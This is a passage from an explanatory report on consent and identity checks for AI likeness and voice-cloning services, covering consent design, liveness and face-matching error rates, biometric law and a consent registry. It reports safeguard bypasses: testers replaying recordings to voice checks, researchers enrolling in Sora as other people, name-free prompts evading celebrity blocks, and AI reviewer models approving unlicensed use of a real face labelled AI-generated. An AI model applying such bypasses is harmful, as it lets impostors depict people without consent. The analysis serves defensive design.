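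| Design | Passed first time | Passed within two attempts | Found it a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | no second attempt | 17% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19% | no second attempt | 19% |
| Highlights with short explanations | 21% | 35% | 41% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 42% | 54% | 31% |
| Highlights, one section per page, timed | 31% | no second attempt | 25% |
| The same, with short explanations | 15% | 44% | 44% |

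In the three designs without a second attempt, parents who failed could still consent, and 97.3% of them did. When asked afterwards, parents mostly agreed that they had read the policy in full and understood its terms (85.4% of answers across all six designs). A tick beside "I have read and understood" is therefore almost no evidence of understanding.

The rule would also have turned away more than half of the parents in the experiment. Across the three designs, 67 of 151 passed, counting second attempts. Some of the others may have understood enough to decide but forgotten a detail by the time of the quiz. The app was fictional and the parents were paid participants, so people with more at stake might read more carefully. It is also hard to tell which feature helped, because the designs differed in several ways at once. Slides did best, but the parents who saw them had also read the plain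 text, and they spent a median of 70 seconds on the policy, compared with 10 seconds for plain text alone.

Solove has the stronger case on cookie banners, because nobody will pass a quiz on every website they visit in a day. But requests to use a person's likeness are rare, the important terms fit on a page, and the provider can show the person what the permission produces, so Frischmann and Rajtmajer have the stronger case there. Solove limits his argument to privacy consent, since consent works differently elsewhere. His four duties are still useful after a good enrolment. For example, if a request falls within the wording of Ana's grant but would shock her, a duty not to thwart her reasonable expectations gives the provider a reason to hold the request.

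### Designing the request

A provider should ask Ana separate yes-or-no questions about recording her, letting colleagues generate videos of her, and, if it wants to, training models. More questions mean more refusals, as Nouwens and colleagues' 8 to 20 points suggest, and a provider may regard this as a loss. But if a person accepts everything with one button and refuses half of it when asked about each use, the single yes did not show that she agreed to each use.

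The questions can divide the permission too finely to be useful. In Nouwens and colleagues' experiment, people selected particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. It would be better to offer Ana a few complete, narrow permissions in plain words, such as "colleagues may make exercise videos for current patients", and let her change the details, than to give her eight empty fields to fill in.

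No option should be selected by default, and the question of who may generate depictions of the person needs the most care. "Only me", "people I choose" and "everyone" should appear together, in the same size and colour, and the person should have to pick one to continue. Choosing "everyone" could reasonably lead to another screen with an example of what strangers might make. The widest permission would then take longer to give than the narrowest, the reverse of most consent banners. A provider that earns money from popular avatars has a reason to resist this, so the rule should not be voluntary.

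Showing Ana sample outputs before she agrees addresses what she is least likely to understand, that a short recording can produce performances she never gave. After the recording, the system could make three private clips, one of her explaining an exercise, one of her speaking a language she doesn't know, and one of her reading a sentence she would dislike but that her chosen settings allow. The third clip matters most, because flattering samples alone would work like an advertisement. Making any clip already depicts her, so the provider has to ask permission to make the clips first, and delete them and the recording if she then declines. The success of the slides in Ma and colleagues' experiment suggests that seeing helps, but those slides explained a privacy policy, and an experiment with people's own replicas would be better evidence.

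A blind person cannot judge such a clip by watching it, so the system should describe the picture in words and play the voice. The buttons also need names that screen readers can announce. In Clarke and Mehrnezhad's audit, only 37% of cookie notices had a meaningful title for screen reader users, and 42% had descriptive button labels.

The check of understanding can be short. Ana might answer three questions: whether a colleague could make her say something she has never said, whether the clinic could use her in an advertisement, and what happens to the videos when she leaves. If she gets one wrong, the system shows her the relevant clip or sentence and rephrases the question. If she still gets it wrong, the provider should withhold only the permission that question concerns. Ana could misunderstand the rule on advertising and still validly agree to exercise videos. This avoids the all-or-nothing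 quiz that turned away more than half of the parents. If she later disputes what she agreed to, her stored answers are also much better evidence than a click.

### The price of approving every output

Having people approve each output looks like the safest design because they see exactly what they are permitting, but it takes time. Suppose a chain of forty clinics takes over Ana's employer, and colleagues across the chain request 200 videos of her a day. At 15 seconds each, she would spend 50 minutes a day approving them, or more than four hours in a five-day week. That time would be unpaid unless her contract provides for pay.

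Fifteen seconds is also too short to watch a two-minute video. Watching all 200 would take six hours and 40 minutes, so she would be approving titles. People who dismiss a banner within eight seconds are unlikely to examine the hundredth clip of the day, yet the provider would record each approval as her specific consent. Corren, in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, argues that consent moves work from companies to individuals, who have to gather the information, make the decisions and answer for bad results. If a video prescribed the wrong amount of exercise and injured a patient, the clinic could point out that Ana had approved it.

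Reviewing each request is worth Ana's time only if she catches bad ones often enough. Suppose she would give up ten hours (36,000 seconds) to prevent one video that she would have refused. If she spends 15 seconds on each request and notices every bad one, reviewing is worthwhile only if more than one request in 2,400 is bad. If she notices half, more than one in 1,200 must be bad. A narrow scope reduces the number of bad requests that reach her, because the system has already refused those outside it, such as the painkiller advertisement.

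Standing permission, which lets requests within the scope go ahead without asking, is therefore the better choice when requests are frequent and similar, the scope is narrow, the requesters are identifiable, and mistakes can be corrected. Ana's exercise videos meet these conditions. Her grant already requires her to watch the first video of each exercise. If the chain has fifty exercise sheets, that would take her 100 minutes once, as long as she would spend approving titles over two days, and she would see what she approves.

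She could also watch ten of each day's videos, picked at random, which takes 20 minutes. A single bad video would have only a 5% chance of being in the sample. But if a careless colleague made one every day, she would have a 64% chance of finding at least one within 20 working days, though patients would have seen some of the bad videos by then.

Approving each output is better when requests are few and any one could do lasting damage. An actor whose replica appears in six advertisements a year can and should spend an hour reviewing each one. The same holds for a politician's recorded message or for a sexual scene, for which the EU's ban requires explicit consent to the particular generation anyway. For cases in between, the rule in Ana's grant works well, as long as Ana, not the clinic, decides what counts as a repeat.

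## Checking that the person who agrees is the person depicted

Ana's correct answers at enrolment are evidence of her consent only if she gave them. Suppose the former patient who copied her photo from the clinic's website opens an account in her name. He can choose narrow settings and answer all three questions correctly, and the provider will then have a thorough consent record for a woman who has never heard of the service. To prevent this, the provider has to check that the person answering the questions is the person whose face or voice is in the samples. If the grant names somebody, the provider also has to check that the name belongs to that person.

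### Declarations

An attestation makes neither connection, however much detail it includes. Until September 2026, Speechify, which sells voice cloning to consumers and software developers, asked developers for the speaker's full name and email address. The developer supplied both details, so a dishonest one could have entered anything.

A declaration is stronger evidence when the provider knows who made it. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that anyone could open an account in Speechify's apps with just an email address. Fred Heiding, a research fellow at Harvard, told Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, that platforms could require verified identification at sign-in so that the authorities can trace abuse. He accepts that users would lose their anonymity. If this requirement deterred half of the dishonest requesters,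 someone with permission would be about twice as likely to tick the box as someone without it. The tick would then be better evidence of permission, but it would still not come from Ana, the person depicted.

### Recorded statements

A spoken statement adds evidence that the depicted person agreed, though the voice may be someone else's. For the personal voice feature of its speech service, Microsoft requires a recording in which the speaker gives their name and says they are aware that a named company will use recordings of their voice to create a synthetic version. The customer can record the statement on Microsoft's website or upload an existing file. The customer also types in the names of the speaker and the company, which must match the spoken ones. Microsoft then uses the statement to verify that the speaker is the person in the voice samples.

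Naming the company helps, because a statement recorded for Ana's clinic does not match a shop that obtains the file. But the statement names no project or date, so the clinic could reuse the file to create a second voice two years later. The wording is also weak, since people can be aware of something without permitting it. Because Microsoft publishes the text in every supported language, anybody can prepare a recording in advance. An uploaded statement therefore shows only that a voice resembling Ana's, real or synthetic, spoke the sentence at some point.

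### Fresh sentences

A sentence that nobody could have predicted shows that the recording is new. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) presents a working demonstration of this idea, which the company, a host of openly released AI models, calls a voice consent gate. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes two short sentences. One gives consent and names the cloning model, and the other is a remark about something ordinary, such as the weather, that adds a wider range of sounds.
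2. The person reads both aloud. Hugging Face recommends accepting sound only from a microphone, never from an uploaded file.
3. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text and compares it with the sentences.
4. If they match, the cloning model starts, and it uses that same recording as its sample of the voice.

The last step prevents the former patient from pairing his consent with Ana's sample, because if he reads the sentences himself, he gets a clone of his own voice. Hugging Face also suggests a variant in which the speaker consents to the use of other recordings. That variant lacks this protection unless the system compares the voices, which Hugging Face left for future versions.

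Speechify now compares the voice of the person consenting with the voice to be cloned. According to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the developer sends the speaker's name and receives a phrase that expires quickly and works only once. The speaker reads it aloud, and the developer submits the recording with the voice sample. Speechify transcribes the recording to check the words against the phrase, and compares the voice with the sample. It returns different error codes for a misread phrase, a different speaker and an unusable recording, so an honest user knows whether to read the phrase again or find a quieter room.

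Speechify shut off the name-and-email route on 23 September 2026, with less than its usual 12 months' notice to developers because it considered unchecked cloning a safety liability. Existing clones still work, including any made with an invented email address. Speechify could ask the speakers behind these clones to read a phrase too, since the evidence it no longer accepts for new voices is just as weak for old ones.

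Runway, which makes AI video and audio tools, has the speaker read a short script and some numbers in its web app. In the script, the speaker confirms that the voice is theirs and gives consent, and the voice must match the sample. Scripts like this and Hugging Face's have an advantage over a random phrase, because the speaker hears what they are agreeing to. One reader commented under Hugging Face's post that strangers sometimes ask people for a voice recording on some pretext, and that these strangers would find it much harder to ask someone to read out a consent to cloning. Ana's sentence could include the scope of her consent: "Staff at the clinic may make exercise videos with my face and voice until I leave."

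### Six services in one test

In March 2025, Consumer Reports found that few voice cloning companies made such checks. Four of the six services it tested accepted a declaration alone, and the other two asked for more. According to NBC Miami, Resemble AI required the user to record audio live, but the testers got past this by playing a recording into the microphone. Descript required a recorded statement that was hard to fake without a clone from another service. Because Resemble AI had a check that could be bypassed, the counts differ. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* lists four firms that failed to take basic steps, while NBC Miami counts five with easily bypassed safeguards.

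Descript's weakness shows that a service's consent check depends partly on its competitors' checks. If one cloning service accepts a ticked box as consent, someone can use it to generate the consent statement that another service requires. Cost was no obstacle in 2025, when four of the six services made custom clones for free and the other two charged $5 and $1.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small, that the study relied partly on information from the companies, and that some companies did not respond. These limits do not weaken the main result, because the testers made the clones themselves, but they mean the test provides little evidence about the rest of the market.

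The test also describes the products as they were in March 2025. Speechify has since changed its developer service, but its migration guide does not cover the consumer and Studio apps. The Consumer Federation of America tested those apps for its July 2026 complaint and found that they showed a script but did not check that anyone had read it. ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it already had further safeguards. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* lists a spoken test called a voice CAPTCHA and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures. That block protects politicians but not Ana. The 2025 results do not show what Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Resemble AI require today.

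### A live face

For video, a provider can capture the face of the person who agrees live and compare it with the reference images. If the former patient uploads Ana's photo, the system prompts him to look into the camera, and his face does not match hers. This comparison requires no name or paperwork, but it does require a liveness check, because otherwise he could hold up another photo of her.

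Sora's "cameo" enrolment, launched in 2025, used one recording both to capture the user's likeness and to prove that they had agreed to its use. *OpenAI's Sora 2 Lets You Put Yourself in an AI-Generated Video* (Jackson, 2025) describes a short, one-time recording of video and audio. The app scanned the user's face and ran a liveness check. As with Hugging Face's gate, there is no separate sample to compare with the recording, so verification depends entirely on the recording being genuine.

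Researchers at Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, enrolled in Sora as other people within 24 hours. They posed as well-known executives and entertainers and succeeded with every person they tried, according to Ostrovsky. OpenAI replied that it was continually strengthening Sora and that the researchers had built a sophisticated deepfake system. Reality Defender's chief executive, Ben Colman, said that any bright 15-year-old could find the tools.

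Reality Defender has a commercial interest in this result, and nobody can calculate an error rate from it without the number of attempts. But it succeeded with everyone it tried, which is unlikely to be luck. The disagreement about skill matters more for Ana than for famous people, because someone who wants a convincing video of a chief executive may be willing to put in the work, whereas Ana's likeness would rarely justify much effort. Google's avatar enrolment, with its head turns and random numbers, is the same general kind of check, but the Sora result doesn't show that it would fail too.

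A false enrolment does more damage than an ordinary false allow. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the launch version blocked videos of real people except those who had consented through cameos. An impostor who passed the check therefore gained the only way to generate a public figure's likeness, along with the controls meant for that person, who had no account and no reason to look for one.

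### Identity documents and wallets

An identity document links a face to a name. The person photographs the document and takes a selfie, and software judges whether the document is genuine and whether the two faces match. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested these steps separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally.

Matching a selfie to a card worked fairly well. The DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers and ordinary smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met the minimum standards on every measure, and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three failed to match more than half of genuine people, perhaps because they were misconfigured.

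Results were much worse for checking whether the card itself was genuine. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that none of the seven systems was robust. The system that wrongly rejected the fewest genuine cards, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine cards but still accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones.

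Matching a person's face to their identity card has a serious weakness, because a forged card can carry the former patient's photo and Ana's name. The face match then succeeds, since both faces are his. The provider could catch him by comparing his face with the samples of Ana, but then it would have little need for the card. Documents are useful when the provider needs a fact that a face match can't establish, such as the person's age or whether they are the actor named in a contract.

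With a digital identity wallet, the provider doesn't have to judge photographed cards. The wallet is an app holding credentials that a government or another trusted issuer has signed cryptographically, and the provider checks the signature, which a forger couldn't produce without the issuer's secret key. A wallet can also confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing their birthday. But a wallet that shares only a name or an age doesn't show whose face is in the samples, and a partner who knows the phone's passcode may be able to use it. A wallet is a good replacement for the document check, but the provider still needs to check the person's live face.

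### How often the checks fail

A face matcher computes a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the matcher less likely to accept two different people as one (a false match) but more likely to fail to recognise the same person (a false non-match). In slides on face recognition, Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the threshold as a policy choice for the system's owner.

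Grother illustrates the improvement in face matching with two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. With one algorithm from 2014, a threshold low enough to match the photos would also have matched 48% of pairs of strangers. With algorithms from 2024 and 2025, such a threshold would have matched fewer than one in two million. Even mid-ranked products are now accurate. In March 2026, an algorithm that ranked 112th among more than 350 on border-crossing photos missed 1.08% of genuine pairs at a threshold that matched one pair of strangers in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

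Impostors are likely to be demographically similar to the people they impersonate. When the DHS compared people of similar demographics instead of random strangers, the median system's false match rate rose 11-fold, and only seven of the 16 systems kept their rate acceptable. One of the better systems, made by Shufti, made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons.

Liveness detection is the weaker step. An active check requires the person to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive one only analyses the picture. In the DHS test, only one of 12 passive systems and three of six active systems met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. One of those three active systems let no attacks through but rejected about 6% of genuine people.

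| Check | System | Genuine people or cards rejected | Impostors, attacks or forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching, border photos | Iris ID, ranked 112th by NIST | 1.08% | 0.0001% |
| Selfie against ID card | Shufti | under 0.68% | under 0.01%; 0.02% for similar people |
| Passive liveness | Paravision | under 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Active liveness | Idemia | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| ID card validation | Easiest on genuine cards | 0.6% | 13.8% |

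The liveness figures cover presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a false face, such as one on paper or a screen, but not injection attacks, in which the app receives a fake video instead of the camera's picture. The figures also depend on the phone. An earlier DHS test found that error rates varied significantly between smartphones, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

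The accuracy of speaker matching depends on the recordings. With clear recordings from similar sources, good research systems make errors in about 1% of comparisons. NIST's 2024 evaluation was deliberately harder. Systems had to compare telephone calls with sound from videos, and speech in one language with speech in another (*Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, 2025). A consent check can face a similar mismatch if the voice sample was recorded in a studio and the consent phrase on a phone. Runway therefore advises people who fail its check to use the same microphone, tone and pace for both recordings, and Microsoft requires the statement and the samples to be in the same language.

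### One hundred thousand enrolments

Low error rates can still produce many wrong decisions when most users are honest. Suppose a service receives 100,000 enrolments, 1,000 of them from impostors. If its check stops 95% of the impostors and wrongly rejects 3% of the genuine people, which is within the range of the DHS results, it stops 950 impostors and rejects 2,970 genuine people.

The check rejects 950 impostors and passes 50. It also rejects 2,970 genuine people, so about 76% of its 3,920 rejections are mistakes. A provider that treated every rejection as attempted fraud would accuse about three honest people for every impostor. Providers should instead offer rejected people another attempt or another kind of check.

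If a check passes 97% of genuine people and 5% of impostors, a genuine person is 19.4 times as likely to pass as an impostor. When one in 100 people is an impostor before the check, about one in 1,900 of those who pass is an impostor. For a tick box, the ratio of the two pass rates is close to 1.

Allowing repeated attempts lets more impostors through. If each impostor gets three tries and each try has an independent 5% chance of success, about 143 in 1,000 eventually pass, instead of 50. Honest users benefit less than the same calculation suggests, because someone rejected for a strong accent or an old phone will probably fail again for the same reason. A second attempt should therefore use a different method whenever possible.

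### Impostors with cloned voices

This calculation changes if the check relies on a voice that impostors can clone. Requiring a fresh phrase doesn't stop them, because a speech generator can say any sentence. Hugging Face acknowledges this weakness in its gate. Matching the voice doesn't help much, since Clark and colleagues' clones came closer to the samples than the speakers' own second recordings did. A threshold low enough to admit Ana when she reads her phrase with a cold will also admit her clone.

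Suppose 600 of the 1,000 impostors use a cloned voice, and the check stops only 20% of them because it detects synthetic speech only occasionally. It still stops 95% of the other 400. Now 480 impostors pass with clones and 20 pass without, a total of 500, ten times as many as before. The 2,970 genuine people it rejects now make up 86% of all rejections. A genuine person is only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as an impostor with a clone, so against those impostors the check is hardly better than a tick box.

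Adding a face check would help, but how much depends on whether the two checks fail for different reasons. If they were independent, and the face check missed 1.7% of impostors, as Paravision's system did with the attacks it was tested against, fewer than nine of the 500 impostors would pass. The face check would reject few additional genuine people, at most about 500. But someone who has prepared a synthetic voice may also have prepared a synthetic face, which would remove most of the benefit. The Sora result suggests that this combination is realistic.

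Contacting the person through a channel that the requester doesn't control is a more independent check. Before activating Ana's avatar, the provider could write to the professional address that her regulator lists, or to the agent of a well-known actor, and wait for a reply. The former patient may have a perfect copy of Ana's voice but no access to her email. This check takes time and doesn't work for people without a public address, so it best suits enrolments that would let strangers use a likeness or that appear to come from somebody famous.

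### What a perfect match leaves out

These checks can establish who is at the microphone or camera, but not why they are there. If Ana's manager stands behind the phone while she enrols, her face and voice will still match. The women whom GirlsDoPorn deceived would have matched too. Google's ban on other people in the background helps a little, but the video doesn't show the person holding the camera.

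After the check, the provider can reduce these risks by waiting a day and then asking the person again, privately and on their own device, whether they still agree. This gives someone whose manager hurried them through enrolment a chance to refuse alone, but it may not give that chance to someone who lives with the person pressuring them. Error rates do not include such cases.

### People the checks shut out

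The 3% of genuine people whom the check rejects are probably not a random sample. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tracks how face-matching errors vary by age, sex and race, and an average can hide large differences. Suppose the check rejects 2% of most users but 12% of a group that makes up a tenth of them. The overall rate is still 3%, but that group accounts for 1,188 of the 2,970 wrongly rejected people, or 40%. A provider should therefore measure the rejection rate for each group as well as overall.

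Requiring a spoken phrase or an identity document excludes some people. People who stammer, or whose speech a stroke has slurred, may fail even when they read the phrase correctly, because the transcription is wrong. Blind people need to hear the phrase and repeat it. Some people have no current identity document, and others may reasonably not want to give one to an avatar company.

Voice cloning can be most valuable to people who can no longer speak, since it can give them back a voice that their family recognises, but they cannot read a verification phrase in that voice. Runway requires the person whose voice it clones to record the verification in its app, with "no exceptions". Speechify's developer service also requires a matching recording. These rules stop impostors, but they also prevent a man with motor neurone disease who can no longer speak from cloning his voice from his own old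 recordings.

A man who can no longer speak could answer the consent questions with an eye-tracking keyboard during a live video call with a member of staff, who would also check his identity document. The provider must still confirm that the old recordings are of his voice. A home video in which he speaks can show this, because the provider can match the face in the video to the face on the call. A speech therapist who has treated him could also confirm his account. All this might take an hour of staff time, which is manageable because few people need it. For someone who expects to lose their speech, it is easier to record the samples and the consent while they can still read the phrase aloud.

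## Recognising real people who never enrolled

Fresh phrases and live face checks protect Ana only on a service that asks her to enrol. The former patient can upload the photo he copied from the clinic's website to a service that doesn't ask. To get a video of a famous person, he may only need to type a name. The provider then has a face or a name, but no evidence of consent from that person. It can refuse all real faces, accept the requester's word, block particular names, or look the person up in a registry of permissions and refusals.

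### Refusing real faces

A provider that refuses every photo of a real person does not need to identify anyone. Its software only has to detect a face and classify it as real or not. Ana gets the same protection as a film star, and neither has to do anything. But the rule also blocks honest requesters, including people who want to animate their own holiday photos. OpenAI began with roughly this rule for uploads to Sora, then relaxed it.

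The rule fails if the system takes a real person for an invented one. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, tested this with a photograph of the author and an AI-generated portrait made from it. Five AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, acted as the reviewer for an image platform. Their instructions required a real person's authorisation for any use of their likeness. A marketing team wanted the picture for a skincare advertisement but had no licence on file.

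The systems approved the request in 5 of 15 runs when it included a record describing the portrait as AI-generated, and in 8 of 15 when the record also named the requester as the file's copyright owner. They approved none of the 30 matching requests that used the ordinary photograph. In all 13 approvals, the stated reason was that an AI-generated image did not show a real person. These results come from one face and a few runs, so they do not show how common the mistake is. But the former patient could easily exploit it by making a portrait of Ana on one service and uploading it to another. Without identifying Ana, a provider cannot tell that portrait from an invented face, so a strict rule has to cover all photorealistic faces.

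A provider can also refuse only certain kinds of depictions of real people. The Grok scandal shows what happens without such a rule. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, reports emerged in late 2025 that users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social platform X, were using it to strip the clothes from photos of real women and children, and that the pictures then spread on X.

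Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, the Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to take proportionate measures against illegal material, including intimate images made without consent. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it must first issue a provisional decision and give the company a chance to respond. In *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, a reply to a freedom of information request from January 2026, Ofcom confirmed that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI, the company that develops Grok. The investigation was still under way, so Ofcom had made no official finding that X broke the law.

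Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* notes that the Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography. Such a chatbot could still make a fake video of Ana selling painkillers.

Grok could have refused without identifying the women. It only had to detect that a photo showed a real person and that the request was to undress them. Providers can prevent some of the worst harm to strangers this way, and almost the only honest users who lose anything are adults who want such pictures of themselves.

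### Accepting the requester's word

When OpenAI began accepting attestations for photos of family and friends in Sora, it helped honest users but moved the risk to the people in the photos, who took no part in the process. OpenAI tried to reduce that risk by setting stricter limits for photos of children and young-looking people than for photos of adults, putting a watermark on every shared video, and taking measures to block public figures who had not enrolled.

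These limits didn't require knowing anyone's name, but they protected people only against uses that OpenAI had restricted. A harmless-looking video of Ana recommending the wrong exercise might have passed all of them. She would also have been worse off than someone who had enrolled, because OpenAI described no way for people in uploaded photos to see or delete videos made from those photos. She could have reported the video only after somebody showed it to her.

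### Blocking named people

A blocklist of names protects people famous enough to be on it. It also hinders requesters who want to write satire or illustrate a news story, and anyone who shares a name with a celebrity. It does not protect Ana, although a model that has never learned her face could not depict her from her name anyway.

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such safeguards work by sending 1,809 prompts to 14 image models in March 2026. The prompts covered 201 subjects, of which 46 were celebrities and the rest were fictional characters and company logos. Three prompts for each subject gave its name, and six only described its appearance. The researchers counted refusals from the services' error codes, and another AI model judged whether each finished image contained anyone or anything recognisable.

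The three openly released models refused no prompts. Stability AI's three commercial models refused about 1% of prompts, and Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about half. Titan, Amazon's Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or fictional character. Leaving out the name usually got past the safeguards. On average, the 14 models refused only 4% to 6% of the celebrity prompts without names. Google's Nano Banana refused more than a third of the descriptions written in sentences, but only 4% of those written as keywords.

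On average, only about 7% or 8% of the celebrity descriptions produced a recognisable result. This is weak evidence that celebrities are safe from requesters who avoid their names, because a language model wrote the descriptions and many were vague. The one for the actor Daniel Craig mentioned short dark hair, blue eyes and stubble, which fits many men. A requester who describes a singer's best-known costume and stage set would give the image generator much more identifying detail. Hoag and colleagues also suggest that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the output. The judging model was right about only 68% of the images in an earlier trial, so small differences between models mean little.

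The benchmark used only text prompts and included no private people, so it doesn't show how these services would treat an uploaded photo of Ana.

A provider that requires enrolment still needs to recognise famous people who never enrolled. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent* reports that videos with the actor's face and voice appeared soon after the app's launch in 2025, although Sora was supposed to depict only people who had opted in, and he had not. OpenAI called them "unintentional generations". A generator that learned Cranston's face and voice in training can reproduce them regardless of the policy, so the provider also has to check the output for them.

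Cranston reported the videos to his union, SAG-AFTRA. After talks with both of them, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and promised to handle complaints quickly. Two large talent agencies, United Talent Agency and Creative Artists Agency, and the agents' trade association also joined the resulting statement. Ana could report a video too, but she has no such organisation to make a provider negotiate.

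### Identifying a stranger to learn what they want

Ana would be better protected if the provider could find out what she wants. It could keep a registry in which people record a permission or a refusal, and search it whenever somebody uploads a photo. But to search by face, the provider has to compute an embedding of the person's face and compare it with the stored ones. If that person never registered, the provider has processed their biometric data without asking them.

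Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is one of the strictest American laws on biometric data. It covers scans of face geometry and voiceprints, but not photographs as such. Before a company collects a scan, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. When a user uploads a photo of a stranger, the provider cannot get the stranger's release before scanning the photo.

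A federal appeals court considered a very similar case in 2024, Zellmer v. Meta. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photos of him. Facebook computed a "face signature" from each face and compared it with the stored templates of users who had the tagging feature turned on. The court held that the Illinois law protects non-users, but Zellmer lost because the signatures could not identify someone for whom Facebook had no template, and so did not count as biometric identifiers. By this reasoning, a provider could search a registry for Ana's face, find nothing and delete the embedding without breaking the law. A provider that kept the embedding, or linked it to a name, would have a much weaker defence. Illinois state courts are also free to read the statute differently.

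European law is stricter. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone, with exceptions. The obvious one is the person's explicit consent, which a system can get when someone registers but does not have from a stranger. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", but Ana's employer put her photo on its website, and publishing a photo does not publish a face template. A third requires an EU or national law that serves a substantial public interest, so legislators could write an exemption for consent checks.

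The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video devices describe a close parallel, in which a hotel uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have explicitly consented, but the EDPB considers the system unlawful unless every other guest whose face it scans has consented too. In a registry search, the registered people are like the VIPs and Ana is like the other guests.

The law therefore puts a heavier burden on checking a face than on copying it. A generator that turns Ana's photo into numbers to reproduce her face does not do so to identify her, so Article 9 arguably does not apply, though the GDPR's general rules still do. Fine explains in *Emerging AI governance considerations in creative industries* that biometric laws generally assume somebody captures an identifier and then uses it within limits. Generative systems create synthetic likenesses instead, and she argues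 that the question is shifting from whether a company processed data lawfully to whether anyone properly authorised the likeness.

### Searching a million faces

Suppose the law allowed the search and the registry held one million faces. The provider uses a matcher that mistakes two different people for the same person once in a million comparisons, a rate that good products can reach. If Ana is not in the registry, any match with her photo is wrong, and each search for her returns one wrong match on average (1,000,000 × 0.000001).

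The chance of at least one wrong match in the million comparisons is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. This assumes the comparisons are independent, and the real figure would vary with how many people in the registry resemble Ana.

| Faces in the registry | Expected wrong matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

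Most uploads will show people who are not in the registry, which makes matches even less reliable. If 10 of every 1,000 uploaded photos show a registered person, the searches produce at most 10 correct matches and about 1,000 wrong ones, so about 99% of the matches identify the wrong person.

A wrong match with a refusal blocks a harmless request. A wrong match with a permission is worse, because it lets the requester use the face of someone who never enrolled on the basis of another person's consent. If the matcher makes one false match per million comparisons and 100,000 of the million registered people allow every use, about one search in ten will wrongly match at least one of them. A face match alone should therefore never be enough to approve a request. Lowering the rate to one false match per 100 million comparisons would cut the chance of a false match with anyone on the register from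 63% to 1%, but the matcher would also miss more of the people who had registered a refusal.

Asking the requester who is in the photo helps much more, because the provider can then compare the photo with one entry instead of a million. The chance of a wrong match falls to one in a million. A requester who falsely names someone with an open permission will fail, because the faces will not match. But the requester can name someone who is not in the registry, so the provider still needs a rule for people without an entry.

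### The Human Consent Registry

A public registry of this kind already exists, although it did not start with faces. RSL Media, a nonprofit that the actor Cate Blanchett founded with Nikki Hexum, Doug Leeds and Eckart Walther, opened the Human Consent Registry at the European Parliament on 23 June 2026. RSL Media has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation.

Registration is free. Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness* reports that it is open to people in the United States and the European Union. They enter their name, their profession and a website or social media account. According to RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026), they also verify their identity, and those with an agent, manager or union can register through that representative. They then choose one of three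 settings for AI use of their identity, which covers name, image, likeness, voice and movement:

- allowed;
- allowed with terms, such as permission, credit or payment;
- prohibited.

The registry converts the choice into a signal that software can read, and gives the person a Human Consent ID.

Ana's name, profession and website would help a provider identify her from a typed name, since several physiotherapists may share her name, but not from a photo alone. The settings are also much coarser than her written scope. Only "Allowed with terms" suits her, and it is useful only if the provider then reads the terms or contacts her.

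No AI company appears to have committed to checking the registry. Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* lists twelve supporters, ten of them actors or other film people, together with Creative Artists Agency and the Music Artists Coalition. At the launch, the co-chief executive of Flawless, which makes AI tools for film, praised the registry but did not announce that Flawless would check it. RSL Media stated only that AI systems "will be able to" check it.

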